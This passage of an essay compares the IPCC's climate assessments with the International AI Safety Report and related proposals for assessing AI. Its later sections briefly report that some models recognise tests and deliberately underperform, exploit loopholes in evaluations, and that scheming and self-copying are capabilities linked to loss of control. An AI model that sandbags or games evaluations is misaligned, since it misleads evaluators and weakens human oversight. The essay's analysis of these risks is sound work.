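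The authors also used relationships that appear across many climate models. In some cases, models that simulate a feature of today's climate in a particular way also tend to have a higher sensitivity. Researchers can observe the real feature and see which models match it best. Some of the newest models had sensitivities above 5°C, but the authors did not treat the models' own sensitivities as separate evidence.

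The final range came from combining several methods. A value of 5°C is possible on the physics alone but fits poorly with evidence from the ice age, and a value of 1.5°C conflicts with the results of several methods. The methods have mostly different weaknesses. An error in cloud measurements, for example, has little to do with an error in ice-age temperatures. Agreement among the methods can therefore justify a narrower range than any one of them supports.

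They concluded that the best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5–4°C and a very likely range of 2–5°C. The summary assigns high confidence to the lower end of the very likely range but only medium confidence to the upper end. "Likely" allows up to about a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside 2.5–4°C. The new likely range is half as wide as the old one, but this was not reassuring, because the narrowing came mostly from ruling out low values.

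### Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive

Climate sensitivity matters for policy, but the authors did not recommend any policies. The IPCC's principles require its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy". Authors can compare the expected damage at 1.5°C and 2°C of warming, for example, but may not write that governments should aim for 1.5°C.

This boundary was less clear at first. In 1988 the UN General Assembly asked the new panel to recommend responses to climate change and elements of a possible treaty. Working Group III, which the United States chaired, became a place for early political bargaining. Governments moved that work to a separate negotiating committee after the IPCC's first report in 1990. Skodvin suggests that the early Working Group III may have protected the other two working groups by giving governments somewhere else to argue about policy.

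Agrawala gives an example of what the rule is meant to prevent. In 1987, workshops linked to the six-member expert group proposed a maximum rate of warming of 0.1°C per decade. Scientists could estimate the consequences of different rates, but in his view they had no special qualification to decide which rate society should tolerate.

Neutrality is harder to achieve than the rule suggests, because a 30-page summary of a 2,500-page report has to leave most findings out, and someone who cares about coastal flooding will choose differently from someone who cares about energy prices. Governments with opposing interests review these choices when they approve the summary line by line. This makes a one-sided summary less likely, but it also gives each government a chance to remove findings it considers inconvenient.

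### A cycle of six to seven years

The IPCC works in cycles. In each cycle, the three working groups produce their reports, a synthesis report combines them, and governments elect a new Bureau for the next cycle. Oweke (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, puts the length of a cycle at six to seven years. The IPCC completed its assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023, at intervals of five to nine years. The longest interval coincided with a pandemic and a cycle of seven reports, more than in any earlier cycle. A seventh cycle is now under way.

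Shorter review periods would not save much time. The three comment periods for the 2021 report took up about six and a half months of the more than four years it took to produce. Authors spent most of the rest reading, drafting, meeting and answering comments, in addition to their normal jobs. The IPCC also tries not to ask governments to review several reports at once, so the working groups can't do everything in parallel.

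For urgent questions, governments can ask for a special report on a narrower subject. In December 2015 they invited the IPCC to assess warming of 1.5°C, and they approved the report in October 2018. Even this faster process took almost three years and required its own outline, author selection, reviews and line-by-line approval.

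## 1990 to 2026: what the IPCC's record shows

The IPCC's procedure has produced six full assessments that its member governments accepted. Their effect on what governments did is harder to establish, because elections, fuel prices, hot summers and lobbying also influence whether governments support a climate treaty.

### Reports and treaties

| Report | What the authors concluded about human influence | What governments did next |
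|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Clear detection in measurements is unlikely for a decade or more | Adopted the climate convention, 1992 |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence" suggests a discernible influence | Adopted the Kyoto Protocol, 1997 |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | The United States rejected Kyoto, 2001 |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases very likely caused most of the recent warming | Left Copenhagen without a binding treaty, 2009 |
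| 2013–14 | Humans are extremely likely to be the main cause since the mid-twentieth century | Adopted the Paris Agreement, 2015 |
| 2021–23 | Human influence is unequivocal | Agreed to begin moving away from fossil fuels, 2023 |

The reports of 1990, 1995 and 2013–14 each came one to three years before a treaty, which fits the idea that agreed science leads to agreed action. The rest of the table fits that idea less well, because the IPCC became more certain with every report but governments' commitments did not become correspondingly stricter. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on the emissions of individual industrialised countries, when the IPCC would claim only a "balance of evidence". Under the later Paris Agreement, each government chooses its own target and does not break the treaty by missing it.

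The timing is also consistent with other causes. Governments decided in Berlin in April 1995 to negotiate binding limits, eight months before they approved the second assessment. In *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025) count the 1992 convention as a success for the IPCC but concede that the IPCC "may not have been the main driver". They think it gave the negotiators a shared base of knowledge.

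The negotiations have also influenced the science. Small island states had long campaigned for a 1.5°C limit, and governments wrote it into the Paris Agreement as an aim before the IPCC had assessed it in any depth. Governments then asked the IPCC for the 2018 special report, which gave the figure much of its scientific standing.

Mitchell, Clark and colleagues compared the IPCC with other environmental assessments in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006). They found that an assessment has influence when its intended users see it as relevant to their decisions, scientifically credible, and fair in whose views it considered. This supports the IPCC's practice of involving governments throughout. But case studies like these can't show what governments would have done without the reports.

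Since the Paris Agreement, IPCC assessments have been an official input to the "global stocktake", in which governments review their collective progress every five years. Civillini (2024) reports in *IPCC's input into key UN climate review at risk* that the sixth assessment played a prominent part in the first stocktake, which ended with the 2023 agreement on fossil fuels.

Global greenhouse gas emissions have kept rising. In its 2022 report on limiting climate change, the IPCC put 2019 emissions at the equivalent of 59 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, 54% more than in 1990. Growth had slowed from 2.1% a year in the 2000s to 1.3% in the 2010s, and at least 18 countries had cut their emissions for more than a decade. Emissions might have been higher without the IPCC, but nobody can measure by how much. Nor can anyone measure how much ICAO's audits affected accident rates, although flying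 did become safer.

### The ozone assessments

Scientific assessments had a much clearer effect on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Under the treaty, governments promised to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Scientists had not yet settled what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica, and aircraft were collecting the decisive measurements in the same weeks that diplomats finished the text.

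Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires governments to review the controls at least every four years, using current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Expert panels report before each review. If the evidence has changed, governments can "adjust" the limits on any substance already in the treaty. They try for consensus, but a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. An adjustment binds every member about six months after notification, without ratification, even if that member voted against it. In this respect it resembles the annexes of the 1919 Paris Convention on aviation more than an ICAO standard.

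Governments have used the procedure repeatedly. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to the start of 1996. The world has since stopped producing nearly all the substances the Protocol was originally meant to control. In their 2022 assessment, the ozone scientists expected the layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 condition around 2066.

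Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives much of the credit to the panels that assessed technology. Engineers from companies that used CFCs sat on these panels and worked out which uses could end, and how soon. Governments could then tighten a limit knowing that industry could meet it. Governments have also acted on the ozone scientists' summary without approving it line by line, which shows that they can trust an assessment without that kind of approval.

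But the ozone problem was easier to solve. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some could profit from selling substitutes. The Protocol also restricted trade with non-members and created a fund to help poorer members pay for the change. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supply most of the world's energy, and many governments depend on income from them. Better assessments would not have removed that difference. Still, the ozone scientists reported to the parties to a treaty that had numerical limits and a quick way to change them, and the IPCC has never had such a treaty to inform.

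Radiation safety is a less dramatic example of the same arrangement. A UN scientific committee has assessed the effects of radiation since 1955 but does not set limits itself. Bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency use its findings to write standards (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025, *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*).

### What governments removed in 2014

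In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of Working Group III's report on limiting climate change. The draft included figures showing emissions by country income group. In these figures, upper-middle-income countries, including China, accounted for most of the recent growth in emissions. After several governments objected, the figures were removed from the summary but remained in the underlying report.

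The 1992 convention divides the world into industrialised countries, which were to act first, and everyone else. Governments were about to negotiate the Paris Agreement, and some feared that a chart grouping countries by income would support a new division that put more of the burden on them.

Some of the report's authors disagreed in *Science* that July about what had gone wrong. *Getting serious about categorizing countries* (Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi, 2014) treated the removal as a real loss of information and called for more research into how to group countries. *Political implications of data presentation* (Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, 2014) argued that political interference was only part of the problem, because nobody can group countries neutrally and the report's authors should have paid more attention to what their choice implied. For example, a chart of current emissions by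 income makes China prominent, while a chart of total emissions since 1850 makes the United States and Europe prominent, though both can be accurate.

Dubash and colleagues are right that the choice of chart was partly political. But when the governments in Berlin couldn't agree on one chart, they could have printed two instead of approving neither.

Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, had a similar experience in the same week. He wrote afterwards that governments had cut almost three quarters of his section of the summary, because any text that made even one government uncomfortable had to go. He noted that many delegates had a conflict of interest because they also negotiated climate treaties for their countries. He suggested renaming the "Summary for Policymakers" the "Summary by Policymakers".

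Researchers who have watched approval sessions report that few governments take much part. About 120 of the 195 members usually attend a plenary, and around 40 are active in approving text, according to Hughes and colleagues. Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia are among the most active. Sessions often overrun, and IPCC-funded delegates from poor countries may have to leave before the end. In practice, consensus among 195 governments therefore means that about 40 worked on the text and the others did not object.

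Outsiders have also tried to influence sessions. In 1995, when business and environmental groups could still speak during approval, observers saw an American industry group working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations, apparently to slow the meeting down. The IPCC restricted such interventions afterwards. Some of the specialists whom Hughes and colleagues consulted would go further and end government approval of summaries. Governments would still approve the outline and comment on drafts, but the authors would have the last word.

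The known deletions mostly concern who should act and who should pay. Governments have had less success changing the physical findings, which authors can support with measurements. In the 1995 session, governments argued at length over which adjective should describe human influence on the climate and settled on "discernible", but they kept the finding.

### Errors and excessive caution

The IPCC's best-known error exaggerated how fast Himalayan glaciers would melt. In its 2007 report on the effects of climate change, the chapter on Asia gave a very high likelihood that they would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Glaciers of that size can't melt so fast. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine interview. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but it was published uncorrected. The claim did not appear in the Summary for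 Policymakers, so governments did not review it line by line.

The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010. That March, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review its procedures. A committee of 12, chaired by the economist Harold Shapiro, concluded in August that the assessment process was successful overall but had weaknesses in management and in the handling of review comments. The committee also criticised Working Group II for assigning high confidence to statements that were vague or had little evidence.

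The IPCC adopted many of the recommendations. It created an executive committee that can act between plenary sessions, a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors. It also gave review editors clearer duties, and its 2010 common guidance on uncertainty responded to the review committee's criticisms. These reforms make a repeat of the glacier error less likely, although the process still relies on volunteers to check thousands of sources.

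*Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, reported the opposite tendency. They compared projections with later observations and concluded that scientists had underestimated several changes, particularly in the reports of Working Group I. In 2007, for instance, the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. This range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, because scientists could not yet model it. The IPCC stated the omission, but a coastal planner who saw only the figures could easily take 59 cm as the worst case. In 2013 the upper end of the projections was nearly a metre. In 2021 the IPCC could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high.

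Brysse and colleagues attribute this caution mainly to scientific culture. Scientists value restraint and distrust dramatic results, so they demand more evidence for an alarming claim than for a reassuring one. The need for consensus probably adds to the effect, since the most cautious author can hold out for a weaker statement.

Caution also protects credibility. The glacier claim was one passage in a report of nearly a thousand pages, but it led to worldwide criticism and an outside review. The low sea-level figures did the IPCC no comparable harm. An organisation that needs both Saudi Arabia and the Marshall Islands to agree has good reason to avoid claims that opponents could later show to be exaggerated. Governments may also accept a finding more readily if they know the IPCC tends to understate.

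This defends the IPCC's reputation better than it serves the people who use its reports. A city that builds its sea wall half a metre too low may flood, while one that builds it half a metre too high has wasted some money. Because the first mistake is so much worse, users need the plausible worst case as well as the range on which everyone agrees. The 2021 report gave them both by describing the two-metre case separately and explaining how little was known about its probability. The evidence for a general bias towards underestimation is also limited, since projections of global temperature have been fairly accurate and a study that looks for underestimates among many projections will find some.

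### How people read "very likely"

The IPCC's fixed vocabulary works only if readers know what the words mean. Budescu, Broomell and Por tested this in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). They gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability each conveyed. Some saw only the words, some could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw the numerical range printed in the sentence.

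The volunteers' estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC authors had intended. They read "very likely" as less probable than the IPCC's scale defines it, and "very unlikely" as more probable. Having the table available did not solve the problem, but volunteers who saw the numbers beside the words came closer to the intended meaning.

Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger scale in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), with more than 10,000 people in 25 samples covering 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers everywhere again took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended, and printing the numbers beside the terms again reduced this effect.

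Misreadings matter most at the ends of the scale. "Very likely" means there is at most a 10% chance that an outcome will not happen. A reader who takes the phrase to mean a 70% chance that it will happen allows a 30% chance that it won't, which is at least three times as high.

The participants were members of the public, while the summaries are meant for officials, who may know the scale or have advisers who do. But ministers and journalists often see only the headline statements, and few are likely to look up a definition. The IPCC could easily fix this by printing the range after the word, but its 2021 summary still gave the definitions in a footnote.

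### The dispute over the 2028 deadline

Governments can't rewrite a chapter, but they decide when authors have to finish it. They have so far been unable to set a timetable for the seventh assessment, failing at six sessions in a row from January 2024 to October 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Approving a timetable normally takes "a matter of minutes", Robert Vautard, co-chair of Working Group I, told Reuters for *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026).

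The cause of the dispute is the second global stocktake, which ends at the UN climate summit in late 2028. Most developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three working group reports by then. Without them, negotiators would have to rely on reports from 2021 and 2022. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya have pressed for more time, as China did for most of the dispute. By October 2026 delegates had narrowed the choice to four timetables (Bomzan 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). Two would complete the reports in September or October 2028, and the other two in February or July 2029.

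The governments that want more time argue that a fast schedule excludes scientists from poor countries, who have fewer resources to publish research and less time for unpaid work. They also say the IPCC loses its independence if it fits its work to a political calendar. Even the fastest timetable would deliver only the first report before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028.

Their critics suspect another motive, because large oil producers are among the loudest advocates of delay. Lisa Schipper, an IPCC review editor, told Reuters that some countries were using the debate as a "stalling tactic". Russia's economy ministry called this a deliberate misrepresentation. Outsiders cannot prove these governments' motives, but their claim to speak for poor countries is open to doubt. The chair of the group of the 44 poorest countries signed a ministers' letter calling for the reports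 to be ready for the stocktake. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that Zambia thought 2028 was possible with safeguards, such as review periods that do not overlap and more support for developing countries.

The IPCC has also lost its largest funder, the United States, which had insisted in the 1980s that the panel be intergovernmental. On 7 January 2026 the US government announced that it would leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the climate convention (Columbia Law School's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*, 2026). The White House said that such bodies put "globalist agendas" ahead of American priorities or dealt with important issues inefficiently. In 2025 it had already told federal employees not to work on the next IPCC report, according to Pulver's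 *Trump withdraws US from 66 international organizations and treaties*. American university scientists can still take part, because observer organisations, as well as governments, can nominate authors.

The IPCC was short of money in any case. In March 2026 the head of the UN Environment Programme warned that the panel's trust fund had spent more than it received for several years (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)*, 2026). The fund pays for scientists and delegates from developing countries to attend meetings, so a shortage would hurt the participation that both sides say they want to protect. The October session in Addis Ababa ended without a budget for 2027, so work might have had to stop at the end of the year.

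Governments averted this by approving about 10 million Swiss francs for 2027 in an online session that ended early on 4 December 2026. Opponents of a 2028 deadline first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the work, but gave up after China joined the majority, according to a French diplomatic source cited in La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas*. Governments also postponed funding for some of the meetings authors need to write the main reports, according to UA.News' *Grupa klimatyczna ONZ odroczyła finansowanie kluczowych spotkań*, which cites Climate Home News.

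The governments again put off a decision on the timetable, this time to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC announced that its work could continue, which Vautard called "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would go on "under very difficult conditions", as Carbon Brief reports in *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). In April the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said that publishing all the reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the governments that wanted a later date have largely got it without persuading the others, because decisions require consensus and they could prevent one by continuing to disagree.

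## 2018 to 2026: from calls for an "IPCC for AI" to the International AI Safety Report

In 2018, France and Canada proposed a panel for AI similar to the IPCC. According to United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*, President Emmanuel Macron raised the idea in March, when he presented France's AI strategy. The article argues that AI is complex and uncertain in much the same way as climate change, so governments would benefit from a shared base of facts against which to measure progress.

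Governments now have a regular assessment of this kind, the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report). Independent experts write it and, unlike with the IPCC's reports, no government approves the text.

### The panel that became a partnership

Canada and France announced their project in June 2018 and published a mandate for an "International Panel on Artificial Intelligence" that December. The planned panel had less in common with the IPCC than its name suggested. The IPCC has to stay neutral on policy, but the new panel's mission was to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI". It would write reports when its members asked for them rather than in regular cycles, and the mandate included no procedure for governments to accept the findings.

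Even this plan shrank, and by the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019 the two countries were proposing a "Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence" instead, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. The United States feared the body would lead to heavy regulation and refused to join until May 2020. The partnership began work the next month, with centres in Paris and Montréal and a secretariat at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Its experts did research and ran projects on particular topics but did not regularly assess the whole field.

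The partnership kept the earlier panel's mission almost word for word, as the terms of reference quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* show. But it dropped the part that most resembled the IPCC, probably in part because no government urgently needed an assessment. The IPCC's first report fed into talks on a climate treaty, and in 2020 there were no comparable worldwide talks on AI. The partnership grew to 29 members but never included China, and the OECD absorbed it in 2024.

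### The Bletchley commission

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 revived the idea. In October 2023 a group including Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. Its experts would regularly assess what AI systems could do and forecast their progress and effects.

A few weeks later the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It commissioned a single "state of the science" report on advanced AI with a one-year mandate, a smaller project than a panel. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, supported the decision, as did the European Union. The report's chair was Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, a co-winner of the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

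The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American think tank that campaigns against regulation, opposed the whole idea. Its *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* repeats three criticisms of the IPCC: that it exaggerates bad news, that its scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments fill author teams with ideological allies. CEI also feared that an AI panel would gain power over products. At the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had persuaded eight technology companies to let governments test their most advanced models before release, and CEI saw this as a step towards requiring official approval.

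The IPCC's record supports some of these criticisms more than others. The 2007 glacier error was an exaggeration, but Brysse and colleagues found that climate scientists had more often underestimated changes. No single government can easily pack a team, because the Bureau chooses the authors. The worry about conformity is better founded, since the IPCC warns authors about it in its guidance.

The Safety Report's writers have no power over products, but other people can use their assessment to argue that someone should. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the January 2025 edition throughout its proposal for a treaty that would let a network of government institutes halt a model's development.

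### How well AI suits this kind of assessment

Some people who want an assessment doubt that the IPCC's methods would work for AI, most obviously because AI changes so quickly. Climate scientists have spent more than forty years improving their estimate of climate sensitivity, a quantity that has barely changed in that time, whereas AI researchers study products that companies replace within months. The UN Panel's figure for task length, a doubling every four to seven months, would mean 10 to 18 doublings in one six-year IPCC cycle. The trend may not last that long, but even a much slower one would make most of the evidence in a report written on that schedule obsolete before publication.

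The speed also weakens peer review, which the IPCC mainly relies on. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out that AI researchers often publish important work without waiting for peer review. People who use such work in an assessment have to judge its quality themselves, so the assessment depends more on who writes it.

Companies also hold much of the evidence, and they have commercial and legal reasons to be selective about what they share. Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries that would collect such data, remove confidential details and pass on the rest. Governments could require companies to report, or protect those that share information from some legal consequences. Aviation rules similarly protect cockpit recordings and witnesses' statements. But accident investigators can usually recover the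 wreckage even if an airline is unhelpful, while an AI intermediary would have no equivalent source of evidence unless the law gave it access.

AI also has no common measure like global temperature. The nearest equivalents are evaluation scores, and Scholefield and colleagues report that rewording a question can change these significantly. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. Failing a test is also weaker evidence of safety now, because some models can recognise a test and may deliberately do badly on it.

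Finally, experts disagree about basic questions. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, have warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The third, Yann LeCun, has dismissed such fears as "complete B.S."

A field can be worth assessing even when its researchers disagree. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, when it thought that clear detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect was at least a decade away, and governments still found the report useful. But climate scientists by then agreed on the basic mechanism and disagreed mainly about the size and timing of its effects, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether some of the worst outcomes are possible at all. An assessment can still show governments which claims are based on experiments, which are based on theory, and what observations would settle the question.

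### Carnegie's proposal for two bodies

Pouget and colleagues based their paper on a workshop held in July 2024 by the University of Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They concluded that no single institution could do everything governments wanted, so they proposed two. Broad participation wins political support but takes time. A narrow focus on advanced AI allows more technical depth, but it puts off countries that care more about the technology's economic benefits or about other kinds of AI. Officials who help write a text are more likely to accept it, but they may weaken it.

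The UN would run a process like the IPCC's. Scientists and governments would together produce a report every few years on a wide range of AI's benefits and risks, with working groups covering different topics. Pouget and colleagues valued the negotiation itself, because the officials who took part would later deal with AI in other international talks and at home. They admitted that copying the IPCC might be too ambitious, since similar bodies had failed to gain the same influence.

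Independent academics would write the other report, at least once a year, on the risks of advanced AI alone. Governments might approve its list of questions but not its answers. This would leave the authors free to discuss uncertain matters such as forecasts, which governments might otherwise fight over. The report would need a permanent home and secure funding. Pouget and colleagues compared three possible hosts:

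| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Global participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. In 2024 they existed in only a few friendly and mostly rich countries, and China was not in their network. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific organisations, has members worldwide but depends heavily on funding for individual projects.

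The two reports would remain separate. The UN could formally request the yearly report as evidence for its own work, but the yearly report could still come out before the UN's and reach different conclusions. Pouget and colleagues cite as a precedent the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change commissioned by the British government. After its publication in 2006, it influenced UN discussions without any formal link to them.

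A practical weakness of the proposal is that two reports on the same risks may disagree, and a government that dislikes one can quote the other. Even if they agree, they compete for the same few experts. Pouget and colleagues thought that if only one process were possible, it should probably be the UN's.

Governments carried out only part of the plan. The yearly report continued, but none of the three hosts took it over. The UN Panel is not the negotiated process that Pouget and colleagues had recommended, because its members serve independently of their governments. As a result, officials don't write or approve the text of either report.

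### How the Safety Report is written

Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the 2026 edition, according to its own account of the process (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, work under him, along with a team of about 30 others, mostly from universities and research institutes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, provide the secretariat.

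Specialists review early drafts of individual sections. A combined draft then goes to several groups:

- an *Expert Advisory Panel*, whose members governments and international organisations nominate
- 24 *senior advisers*, most of them academics
- reviewers from *civil society and industry*, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI

The writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate". IPCC authors, by contrast, must respond to every comment, and the IPCC publishes the responses. AI companies can comment on a text about their own products, though they can't veto anything, and outsiders have less chance to see what effect the companies' comments had than they would with the IPCC.

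Governments do not control the content of the International AI Safety Report. The advisory panel gives "technical feedback only", and the writers, led by the chair, have full discretion over it. No delegation could have removed a chart from the report, as governments did with the IPCC's summary in 2014. But no government has accepted the report's findings either. China nominated an expert who could comment on a draft, but this doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything in the report. The report also makes no policy recommendations.

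This much control would be a problem if the chair chose only people who shared his views. Bengio has strong opinions on policy. In *Yoshua Bengio*, a February 2026 interview in Transformer, he argued, though not as chair, that an international agreement on AI was in countries' rational interest. But his contributors hold a wide range of views. The senior advisers include Hinton and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, who thinks that AI will change society gradually, like earlier technologies. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor is one of the writers.

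#### How the writers report disagreement

The International AI Safety Report handles disagreement mostly in the text itself. The 2026 edition, for example, describes how some economists expect new jobs to replace the ones that AI destroys, while others expect a large fall in employment and wages. Each section also lists gaps in the evidence.

Panel members could record dissent from the interim report of May 2024, and Ireland's representative did, objecting to a tone he considered "excessively negative". Recorded dissent is more informative than silently deleting a sentence, because readers can see both the finding and the objection.

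The International AI Safety Report is less precise than the IPCC about uncertainty. The executive summary of its 2026 edition uses "likely" and "plausible" without giving probabilities. A fixed scale might not help much where data are scarce, but readers will interpret such words differently, as they do the IPCC's.

### Three editions and two updates

The writers timed each edition for an international summit on AI:

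| | May 2024 (interim) | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | Seoul | Paris | Delhi |
| Countries on the advisory panel | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Organisations on the panel | EU, UN | EU, OECD, UN | EU, OECD, UN |
| Scope | Capabilities, risks and technical safeguards of general-purpose AI | Similar, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment | "Emerging risks" at the frontier |

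General-purpose AI means models and systems that can do many different tasks, such as writing text and computer code. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio explained that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower report would complement the UN Panel's work. The change brings the Safety Report closer to the yearly report that Carnegie proposed, but makes it less useful to governments whose main concern is access to the technology. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, stressed fair access to computing power and data, which the report largely doesn't cover.

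The 2026 edition also contains forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to faster progress than today. IPCC authors use scenarios similarly, to explore what might happen without predicting it. Even in its narrower form, the report has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

#### One finding through the editions

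The findings on "loss of control" show how the evidence has developed. The term describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. In May 2024, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* could report only that experts had different views on the risk.

Experts still disagreed about the overall danger in January 2025, but the International AI Safety Report now listed nine capabilities that would make loss of control more likely, including scheming, a model's awareness of its own situation, and its ability to copy itself without help. Researchers could look for these capabilities despite their disagreement.

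The February 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Models were also more often telling tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations. Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

A yearly report suits a change like this well. In less than two years, part of a theoretical dispute became a set of observations that other researchers could check. Yearly publication also let the writers revise their conclusion while many readers still remembered the earlier one.

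The International AI Safety Report's reassurance about "current systems" is based on evidence published before December 2025, so it applies to the models that existed then. Anthropic's Mythos model appeared after that date. Someone who reads the report in late 2026 may think the reassurance also covers newer models, which the report did not assess.

Task length shows how large the gap can become. The 2026 edition estimates that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At the UN Panel's rate of doubling, half an hour would become between 100 minutes and four hours within a year. The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) mentions tasks of "multiple hours". This is compatible with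 the half-hour estimate if systems complete the longer tasks only some of the time, but a minister who sees only one figure could get quite the wrong impression.

#### The Key Updates

In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in Transformer that a single yearly report could not keep up with advances in AI, and they introduced shorter "Key Updates" (*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*). The first, published on 15 October, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, published on 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025).

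The updates show an advantage of leaving governments out of the approval process. An IPCC special report takes almost three years, partly because governments must agree on the outline and the summary. The Safety Report's team published two updates within eleven months of a full edition. But no update appeared between December 2025 and the publication of the February edition. Irregular updates also help only if readers know that they exist and which parts of the full edition they replace.

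### The evidence dilemma

The speed of AI development also causes the evidence dilemma, which the Safety Report described before the UN Panel did. A government that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm, but one that acts early may adopt rules that don't work and are hard to remove.

Companies faced a version of this problem in 2025, when several tested whether new models could help novices develop biological weapons. The tests didn't prove that the models could, but they couldn't rule it out, so the companies released the models with additional safeguards. The safeguards cost them something before they had proof of the danger, but much less than withholding the models would have.

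A choice of this kind is easier if the early step does little harm and can be reversed. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can relax a safeguard that proves unnecessary or tighten one that proves too weak, but it can't recall a model's weights once it has published them. This is a reason to demand stronger evidence before the release of open-weight models than before most other decisions. Doing so also has a drawback, because researchers and poorer countries benefit from these models.

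Researchers have proposed several ways to make the dilemma less severe, including agreeing on the response in advance. Under an "if-then" commitment, a developer promises to take certain precautions if a test shows a certain ability, so nobody has to argue about the response once the result is known. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that describe how they plan to manage such risks. The frameworks are mostly voluntary, and a company can revise its own when a promise becomes inconvenient.

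Righetti suggests designing tests around the decision governments may have to make, by first asking which result would persuade policymakers and the public that a model is too dangerous. One of his examples is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such trials could give clearer evidence than exam scores, but they are slow and expensive, and researchers can safely test only harmless substitutes for the dangerous steps.

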